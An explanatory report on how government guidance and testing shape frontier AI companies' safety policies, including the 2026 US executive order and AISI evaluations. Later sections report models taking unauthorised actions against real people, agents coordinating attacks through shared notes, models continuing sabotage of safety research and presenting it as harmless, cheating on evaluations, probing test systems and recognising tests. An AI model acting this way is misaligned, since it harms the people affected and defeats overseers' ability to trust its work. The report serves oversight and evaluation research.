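| Make a structured argument that a model is safe enough (GovAI and AISI, from 2024) | Google DeepMind, May 2024: a range of possible safeguards | Google DeepMind, February 2025: a safety case for every critical capability before general release |
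| Prepare to pause if safeguards are not ready (UK government, 2023) | Anthropic, May 2025: no training or release of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic, February 2026: any promise to delay depends partly on competitors |
| Set thresholds that different observers would apply in the same way (UK government, 2023) | Google DeepMind, earlier version: a doubling of the historical rate as an example for AI research | Google DeepMind, later version: no figure |

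Safety cases are the best candidate for a change in policy text that government influenced. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* offered "a spectrum of mitigation options". In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) promised to write a safety case and make a model generally available only if an internal governance body approved the case. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research (Google DeepMind, 2025).

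But Google DeepMind could not have been responding to the published version of *Emerging Practices*, because it released version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, the day before AISI researchers submitted the paper. The company may have seen a draft or talked to the researchers. The GovAI paper had also named Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2024 among the developers already interested in safety cases. Google DeepMind said it made the change because all critical capabilities deserved such a thorough process.

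Google DeepMind adopted only part of the safety case idea. The GovAI researchers described an independent third party as the typical reviewer of a safety case, and AISI suggested having outsiders look for faults in one. The company instead gave the review to its own governance body. Google DeepMind now has to explain its reasoning more fully, but this arrangement leaves outsiders no better able to check it.

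Anthropic's pause commitment shows that guidance does little to constrain a company that changes its mind. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection. British advice on pausing had not changed when Anthropic made the next major revision. The person who led that revision wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had pushed for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. They thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

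The same revision moved towards another British recommendation, outside verification. In version 3.0, Anthropic included rules on how external reviewers would be chosen, what access they would get and what their reviews would contain. According to Anthropic's list of changes, version 3.2, from April 2026, let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and approve the choice of reviewers. This is weak evidence that the government caused the change, because it came more than two years after the British document and the person who led the revision presents the move towards external review as part of the same internal project.

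Companies have struggled most with the recommendation to set thresholds that different people would apply in the same way. Google DeepMind writes in version 3.1 of its policy that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The British government anticipated some of this difficulty in 2023, when it warned that the science was too new for any fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably, and that companies would have to use other evidence too. Better tests might help more than further advice to be precise.

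### Who influenced whom

The clearest effect of government was on publication. The seven companies answered the same questions in October 2023 because the British government had asked them to. It is less clear that the request led to full policies, since Anthropic had published its policy five weeks earlier and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already preparing theirs.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, links to the British guidance in its notes, as does version 3.1, which is a direct sign of influence on content. Version 3.1 describes the framework as "informed by the broader conversation" on such policies and lists the British document first among its links, followed by work from METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The links show that the company knew the British guidance and considered it relevant, but not which sentences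 came from it.

Companies' influence on government guidance is better documented than the reverse, and a company that follows such guidance may be following advice it helped write. Both British overviews drew on companies' ideas. In the United States, the AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations between the two drafts on misuse. The Alliance has an interest in appearing influential, but NIST also says it revised the draft in response to comments.

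Companies and governments have also learned from the same outside researchers. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), METR played a crucial role in popularising companies' safety policies and set out five main components for them. Feakins and colleagues trace both AISI's safety-case templates and the safety-case language in company policies to the same early papers, including the GovAI paper.

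Some of the researchers have worked both inside and outside government. Marie Buhl was the lead author of the GovAI paper in 2024 and of AISI's *Emerging Practices* a few months later. With Schuett, Williams and colleagues, she also helped write the comments GovAI submitted to NIST on the first American draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. When a company adopts an idea from this group, readers cannot tell from its policy whether the idea came through AISI, GovAI or a conversation at a conference.

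Companies also copy one another. GovAI expected Anthropic's 2026 policy revision to influence other developers. It hoped they would adopt Risk Reports like Anthropic's, but worried they would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The public evidence can rule out some causes of a policy change, such as a paper published after it. It also shows that companies helped shape the government guidance. But when governments and outside researchers recommended the same thing, as they did with thresholds and safety cases, the evidence doesn't show how much each influenced the policies. Drafts, meeting records or interviews with the people who wrote the policies might settle some cases.

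A recommendation that began with government would be easier to trace. The October 2026 guidance may provide one, because in it the agencies give specific definitions of control incidents and near misses and ask developers to report to government. Anthropic's current policy dates from July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists the April version of its framework as the latest, so both predate the guidance. If the next versions use the agencies' definitions, government influence would be a more convincing explanation than it is for safety cases.

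## What access government testers get, and which models they never see

Governments can write guidance without a company's permission, but they usually need permission to test a closed model in depth or before it goes on sale. A closed model runs only on its developer's servers. Once it is on sale, a government laboratory can use it as any customer does. By then the public has it too, and its safeguards are on, so the laboratory learns little about what the model could do if someone got past them.

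### What companies have agreed to provide

The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, it had published the results of two pre-release tests it ran with the UK AI Safety Institute, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

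When CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST announced that the government had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

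According to NIST, developers "frequently" provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will fail a biology test even if it could answer the questions. Developers may not always provide them, however, and NIST did not explain who decides.

Other terms are vaguer. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing, but it did not announce a right to see a company's internal tools and test results, or a minimum testing time. The lack of a minimum could matter a good deal, because rushed testers have less time for elicitation and may get a misleadingly low score.

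NIST did not announce any promise by the companies to wait for CAISI's findings before releasing a model. It describes the result it hopes for as "voluntary product improvements", so if CAISI finds a problem, the company decides whether to delay the release.

By February 2024, AISI, which also relies on companies' consent, was testing models before their release. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers dangerous abilities and safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access to frontier models as fragmented, with companies improvising different terms for different outsiders.

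Some of AISI's access goes well beyond what a customer gets. In 2025 it examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment before Anthropic released the model. By July 2026 it was trying to get past the internal monitors that frontier companies use to catch misbehaviour by their own AI, work that no outsider could do without the companies' help.

Deep access also carries risks. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, AISI connected models to the internet and switched off key safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. AISI has since tightened its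 security but says that work remains. Until that work is done, companies have a fair reason to hesitate before handing over a model with its safeguards removed.

AISI's access also depends on American policy, because most of the companies it works with are American. As written, the Commerce Department's June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic covered British government testers too.

### The June 2026 order, step by step

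Ten days before the export-control order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary route to models through the national security agencies. Under the text that the White House published, it works like this:

1. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

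2. The director of the NSA decides which models meet that level, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

3. A developer may approach the government while it is still building a model and ask whether the model qualifies.

4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The access comes with rules on confidentiality, security and use.

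5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

6. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The 30 days come before the model goes to trusted partners, although some summaries describe them as the 30 days before public release. The difference matters when a company releases a model in stages. Anthropic let about 150 organisations in cyber defence use a preview of Claude Mythos before publishing it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Under the order, the government would have had access before that preview. The order sets 30 days as a maximum and has no minimum.

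David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that cutting the period from 90 days to 30 would let companies take part without delaying their releases. The shorter period makes it easier to take part, but if testers find a serious problem near the end, the company may already have a launch date set and customers waiting.

Developers that refuse access can still receive the designation, as Christopher Koopman, who runs a think tank called the Abundance Institute, has pointed out. The order attaches no duties to the designation, but it also provides no way to appeal it. The NSA could presumably test a model from a developer that stayed out only once the model was on sale.

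CAISI has only a small part in this process. The order lists the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, among several offices to consult. Even that was a late addition, since BGR found that the May draft had left out the commerce secretary. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies with existing CAISI agreements to work out how the two arrangements fit together.

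Executive Order 14409 gives the government no veto over a launch, but the export-control order showed that the government could still cut off a model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) judged the legal authority for the export-control order plausible but the facts unclear. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argued that the United States has no trusted, standard way to evaluate a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem.

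The lack of intermediate options could make voluntary testing harder. A tester who finds a moderate weakness can recommend a fix but cannot require one or order a short delay. The company may worry that an honest disclosure will lead to a shutdown.

### A framework the public has not seen

The White House finished the detailed framework on time but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the final version with a selected group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia.

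The public knows of the framework's contents through people briefed on that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible.

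A nearly finished model is the best guide to what customers will get, and testing it avoids wasting effort on versions the company will change. But testing this late leaves less time to retrain the model or rebuild its safeguards, and the government learns little about the months of development before the test.

Several groups have tried to get the text released. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September, arguing that secrecy favours the largest companies, which know the rules while smaller competitors have to guess. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September for the framework, the names of the participants and its legal basis (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

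The government's first response was 132 pages, nearly all blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October, the government refused to release another 30 records. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists among them a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". In early November, three months after finishing the framework, the government had still not published it.

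It cited the exemption for classified information as one of its grounds for withholding the document. That seems hard to reconcile with what a White House official told Axios in August: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model on published questions and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA most. It is less clear why the public cannot know how long the government keeps a model, which companies take part or what happens after a bad result. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the arrangement is voluntary in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan it was a "de facto licensing regime".

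Secrecy limits what the framework can add to company safety policies. A company could respond to a classified assessment by strengthening its safeguards, which would make the public safer. But it could not disclose in its published policy which government threshold it had crossed, so readers could not check whether it had responded adequately.

### Models that stay inside companies

The reach of each route depends on the kind of model:

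| Model | CAISI's agreements | AISI's arrangements | The June 2026 framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, close to release | If the company has an agreement | If the company consents | If the company opts in |
| Closed, used only inside the company | If the company offers it | If the company offers it | No release date to start the window |
| Closed, from a developer that takes no part | After release, as a customer | After release, as a customer | No early access |
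| Open-weight | Freely, after release | Freely, after release | Excluded |

Internal deployment is a serious gap because a model can do harm before anyone plans to sell it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the breach to early May, when AI agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal code store. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial attacks and divided up the work. A government test in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent this.

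CAISI sees some unreleased models, as its own count of evaluations shows. But it sees only those that companies choose to provide, and outsiders cannot tell what share of the strongest models that is.

The gap may be growing. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did so would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would never reach the point at which the June framework offers a review. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

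The framework would reportedly restrict employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, and Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, companies would have a reason not to submit their best models, because they would lose some internal use of them for up to a month.

### Developers that take no part and models anyone can download

CAISI's agreements of 2024 and May 2026 cover five developers. Amazon and Meta, which both publish safety policies, were not among them. Axios reports that many companies with less advanced systems also appear likely to fall outside the June framework. Excluding them is sensible if their models are weaker, but confirming that requires testing the models.

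Chinese developers have even less reason to join. A source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that." Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so governments can still test them. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability.

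This kind of testing comes after release. If a laboratory finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, the company can withdraw the model or add a filter, but people already have copies of an open-weight model and can remove its safeguards. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked for biological models, but that further training might restore what the developer had left out.

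AISI also reported in July 2026 that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyberattacks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. So even if a company protects a new closed model well, attackers may be able to get similar cyber abilities without those protections only about half a year later.

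This measurement is directly relevant to exceptions for marginal risk, such as Anthropic's. A public estimate of the gap makes it harder for a company to exaggerate what is freely available in order to use such an exception. If the gap keeps shrinking, the estimate could also help a company justify weaker safeguards.

The June framework exempts all open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three people familiar with the policy and noted that open models do not yet match the best American ones. The exemption spares open-model developers a delay, but some of them dislike it and told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

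### Risks outside the national security remit

The order's classified process measures only cyber ability. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model on that measure. CAISI's wider remit includes biology and chemical weapons, so its own agreements fill part of this gap.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named four risks he thought testers should examine: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he published this two days before the export-control order. The last two risks fit poorly with a remit focused on attacks by foreign states and criminals. But Anthropic has struggled to apply its own threshold for automated research,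 and an outside measurement might help.

AISI tests for more than the American bodies do. It has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research or copy themselves to other computers, and it has studied how well they persuade people and help with fraud. Britain could cover some of what the American bodies leave out if American companies and the American government let it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. In October, Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

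### Whether compulsion would get testers more

The best argument for voluntary terms is that they have already given government testers deep access. To test a model without its safeguards, or to attack a company's internal monitors, testers need the company's engineers to set up a special version, explain odd results and try out fixes. A company acting under a legal order might provide only what the law listed and leave its lawyers to discuss anything more.

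Companies can also gain from cooperating. Another law firm analysis, Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, suggests that taking part early could help a developer build credibility with national security agencies and influence the choice of trusted partners.

Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to ask for another two weeks, or for internal test results the company would rather keep private, because they also want access to the next model. This effect would be hard to see from outside, because nobody records the requests that testers decide not to make. The company also chooses which model to submit and when, so even testers who aren't afraid to ask for more can examine only the models they are given.

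Amodei's proposal to make testing mandatory weakens the claim that compulsion would ruin cooperation. OpenAI asked for mandatory CAISI testing in the same month, and it and Anthropic have worked with the American testers longest. Both companies also have commercial reasons to want a mandate, since it would put their competitors through the same tests, but they evidently don't expect it to make working with the testers impossible.

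A law could also set a minimum. It might require a company to tell the government about its most capable models, including those it uses only internally, and to allow a fixed period for testing. Deeper work, such as special versions and joint research, could stay voluntary. This would address the main weakness of the present system, that a company can keep a model from testers by not offering it. It would do much less about open-weight models from abroad, which governments can already test but cannot recall.

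## How government tests inform decisions about dangerous capabilities

Once testers have access to a model, they have to turn a general worry, such as whether the model could help with cyberattacks, into something they can measure. Government testers in Britain and the United States can make that measurement more accurate, but the company still decides whether the result means the model has crossed a threshold.

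### One evaluation from start to finish

Testing whether a model could run a cyberattack for someone with little training takes a government laboratory about eight steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes many of them.

1. The testers define the threat. They decide who the attacker is, what the attacker wants to break into, and which steps that person could not manage alone. Governments' classified knowledge of real attacks is most useful here. In the United States, experts from several agencies give CAISI regular feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NIST.

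2. They build tasks that stand in for those steps. In AISI's cyber tests, the model must find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated system, by reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a security flaw. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse.

3. They set a human baseline so that they can interpret the score. AISI gave its biology questions to people with PhDs. For cyber tasks, it asked experts to estimate how long each one would take a person, which is less reliable than timing people. A government can pay for a baseline once and use it for every company's models.

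4. They draw out the model's full ability, often with a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and split a task into parts. A company in a hurry to release a model has little reason to look hard for a higher score. A government laboratory doesn't have that conflict.

5. They score the attempts. A program can check whether the model found the flag. AISI uses other AI models to grade long written answers, and its staff also read transcripts of what the tested model did, in case it found the flag by a forbidden route.

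6. They estimate the uncertainty. AISI usually runs each task ten times on each model, because a model may pass a task once and fail it the next time.

7. They report to the company. Here a government laboratory can add a comparison that no company could make alone, because it can run the same secret tasks on competitors' models, sometimes before release. AISI had studied more than 30 systems by late 2025. Its public report shows overall trends and avoids ranking developers, so outsiders see less of this comparison.

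8. The company weighs the government's result alongside its own and applies the wording of its policy.

### How many tasks a verdict needs

In an invented example, a company's policy sets a threshold at 50% success on a certain kind of hacking task. A government laboratory gives the company's model 40 independent tasks, and the model passes 17, or 42.5%. The model appears to be below the threshold, but 40 tasks are a small sample of those the laboratory could have chosen. A different 40 might easily have given 15 passes, or 21, which is above the threshold.

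Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of *p*. Here the standard error is √(0.425 × 0.575/40), or about 7.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 27% to 58%. This range includes the 50% threshold, so the laboratory cannot rule out that the model has reached it.

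If the model instead passes 170 of 400 independent tasks, its success rate is the same but the standard error is only about 2.5 points. The interval runs from about 38% to 47%, so the laboratory can rule out a success rate at the threshold, at least for the way it tested the model.

| Invented test | Passes | Success rate | 95% interval | Verdict at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small set of tasks | 17 of 40 | 42.5% | 27% to 58% | Undecided |
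| Large set of tasks | 170 of 400 | 42.5% | 38% to 47% | Below |
| Large set, better elicitation | 236 of 400 | 59% | 54% to 64% | Above |
| Large set, better elicitation, 40 dishonest passes removed | 196 of 400 | 49% | 44% to 54% | Undecided |

The third row shows how better elicitation can overturn the verdict. When the testers raise the limit on how much computing the model may use, it solves 66 of the tasks it had failed. The same model is now clearly past the threshold. The earlier interval accounted only for chance in the choice of tasks, so it would have been just as narrow if the testers had put little effort into elicitation. In the last row, reviewers find that the model cheated on 40 of the tasks it passed, and the verdict becomes uncertain again.

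A laboratory needs more tasks the closer the model is to the threshold. With a score of 42.5%, about 170 tasks would have been enough to rule out 50%. With a score of 48%, it would take about 2,400, and few laboratories are likely to have that many. A policy therefore needs a rule for inconclusive results. The cautious rule is to treat the model as though it had reached the threshold, as three companies did for biological weapons in 2025.

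Repeating tasks helps less than adding new ones. Ten runs of 40 tasks produce 400 results, but a model that lacks the technique for one task will probably fail it all ten times. AISI has published a statistical tool, HiBayES, that accounts for this kind of grouping. Another AISI tool, optstop, runs more tests where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

Elicitation makes a large difference in real tests too. AISI found that in late 2024, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, by almost 40% over a minimal setup. In 2026, AISI showed that standard limits on computing affect how capable an agent appears and how fast the field seems to be moving. If a policy sets a 50% threshold without specifying a computing budget, the company can influence the result by choosing the budget.

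### What AISI found about cyberattacks

In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, which are suited to a person with less than a year's experience. By late 2025, they completed half of them on average. That year AISI also tested the first model able to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long an expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI found that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trend.

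Finding one flag is only part of an attack, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long sequence of steps. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did significantly better on these than earlier models. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

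In the July 2026 test that led to unauthorised actions against real people, AISI was comparing an old range with a new one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, or about nine times per model on each range if it divided the runs evenly. AISI had chosen the risky settings to match what a capable human attacker could do, so a laboratory that cuts off internet access to avoid the danger may underestimate what a model can do.

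### What AISI found about biology

AISI's simplest biology test is a set of more than 280 open-ended questions about topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. PhD-level experts scored 38%. Models overtook the experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models did up to 60% better than the experts, which implies a score of about 61%. This is strong evidence that models know a lot of biology, but a person can know the answers and still fail at the laboratory work.

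AISI therefore also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. AI graders score each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means it lacks something essential. To check the scores, AISI had some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory, and they were feasible. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

The test closest to a company's threshold measured how much a model helps a beginner. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Some used frontier models and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

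Odds are easy to misread. Suppose hypothetically that 20% of the internet group had succeeded. Odds 4.7 times higher would mean that about 54% of the other group succeeded, with an interval of about 41% to 66%. Even 41% would be a large improvement over 20%.

This result bears directly on OpenAI's threshold for help to novices. It doesn't match the threshold exactly, because the internet now contains material newer than OpenAI's 2021 baseline and because writing a protocol is easier than carrying one out. AISI also found that models in 2025 still struggled to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA, from start to finish, partly because they joined sequences in the wrong order. A company could reasonably cite the first finding as a reason for stronger safeguards and the second as a sign that some obstacles remained.

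### Whether Claude models would sabotage safety research

AI companies increasingly use their own models for safety research, and a model that secretly did this work badly could make later models more dangerous. In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported results for four Claude models: Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which AISI tested before their release, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

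In the first test, each model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and had to finish a whole task without human help. In some of the 297 scenarios, the research threatened the model's continued operation. AI graders and human reviewers looked for sabotage and found none. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier study by AISI researchers (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), also found no confirmed sabotage in four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Models often refused to help with safety research in those earlier rounds, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

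Finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios does not rule out a low rate of it. If the scenarios were independent and typical of real work, the true rate could be as high as about 1% (statisticians estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of trials). At that rate, a company that gave a model thousands of research tasks could expect dozens of cases of sabotage.

The second test started with the sabotage already under way. Another model wrote realistic records of sabotage attempts, and AISI cut them off at various points and presented them to the tested model as its own earlier work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. When it continued from a record that included reasoning about sabotage, Mythos Preview presented the work as harmless in 65% of cases, while its private reasoning showed otherwise.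 Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did this in 5% to 8% of cases.

AISI considers the second test less direct evidence, because a model may never encounter such a situation in real use. But AI agents sometimes take over work that other agents began, and a model that inherits sabotage ought to expose it. AISI doesn't yet know whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to start it.

### From a government result to a company's classification

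Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government result changed a company's classification of a model or only confirmed it. To show which happened, a system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and safeguards, would have to give the company's initial classification, the government's finding and the final classification. Without the initial classification, readers cannot tell whether it changed.

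Two important decisions, the extra biological safeguards of 2025 and OpenAI's pause on its Astra model, appear to have begun with the companies' own findings. On 28 September 2026, nearly four weeks after OpenAI announced Astra's classification, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. That finding is about how the model behaves, and it came out too late to explain the classification, although AISI may have told the company more in private.

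A government result can also fall outside the policy. AISI found that Mythos Preview was much better at multi-step cyberattacks, but this finding could not trigger a threshold in Anthropic's current table because the table leaves out cyberattacks. The sabotage results are easier for Anthropic to use, since it argues in its Risk Report that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Mythos Preview's continuation rate is a reason to question that claim, while Opus 4.7's results support it.

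### Models that cheat

Evaluators who use a capability test assume that a model that solves the task did so by the intended route. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried a different route. AISI had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It defines cheating as any shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task's scope, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

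The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested tried to cheat, with GPT-5.4 doing so in 14.1% of runs. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating, and that model may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI thinks training methods matter a good deal.

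In one case, AISI had mistakenly set up a task that no model could solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. The task should still be scored as a failure, but the attempt is evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure, and a company that saw only the score would miss it.

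Asking the models about the cheating afterwards did not help much. They did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left the cheating out, and sometimes it discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model took it anyway. So AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before it publishes results. AISI knows of no cheating that has inflated a published score, but it could have missed cheating that was hard to detect. CAISI has had the same problem and, according to NIST, built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

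### Models that recognise a test

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. A model that recognises a test could also look less capable by deliberately doing badly, or behave better than it would in real use. In the sabotage study, all four Claude models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked. The study does not show that they noticed without being asked or changed their behaviour, but their ability to tell the difference makes the absence of sabotage less reassuring.

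Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment and tried to remove clues about where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to find in practice than cheating. By December 2025, AISI had found that some models could underperform when told to, but it had no evidence of any doing so unprompted. For a company near a threshold, underperformance matters more than cheating, because reviewers can remove passes obtained by cheating but can't easily credit a model with successes it withheld.

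### Tasks that are too easy and deadlines that are too short

A test can also stop being useful when models pass nearly all of it. METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR placed this near the upper limit of what it could measure without new tasks. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not how far the model is from a higher one.

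The same is happening in biology. Models now beat PhD holders on AISI's questions, so that comparison no longer helps a company distinguish its new model from its last one. Testers need harder tasks, such as trials with novices in a laboratory, which take longer to prepare and run.

Testers often lack time. AISI warned that checking for cheating delays reliable results and can, in the worst case, invalidate them. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly affected in this way. AISI fears that faster releases will put more pressure on outside testers to skip checks. The 30 days allowed under the June 2026 order might be enough to run existing tasks, but probably not to design new ones, raise the computing limits and read all the transcripts if something looks wrong.

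### The dispute over perplexity

A measure that needed no tasks would avoid some of these problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argued on 22 November 2026 that developers should use one such measure, perplexity, to compare their models and to help set shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models have lower scores. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of it. They can then show the model new text and record the probability *p* that it gave to each piece that actually came next. The average of −ln *p* is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

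Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would cross a limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but listed three drawbacks of using loss to set a limit.

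His first objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit set between those losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

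Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond. According to a Chinese news report on his post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. He also thinks a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has some evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

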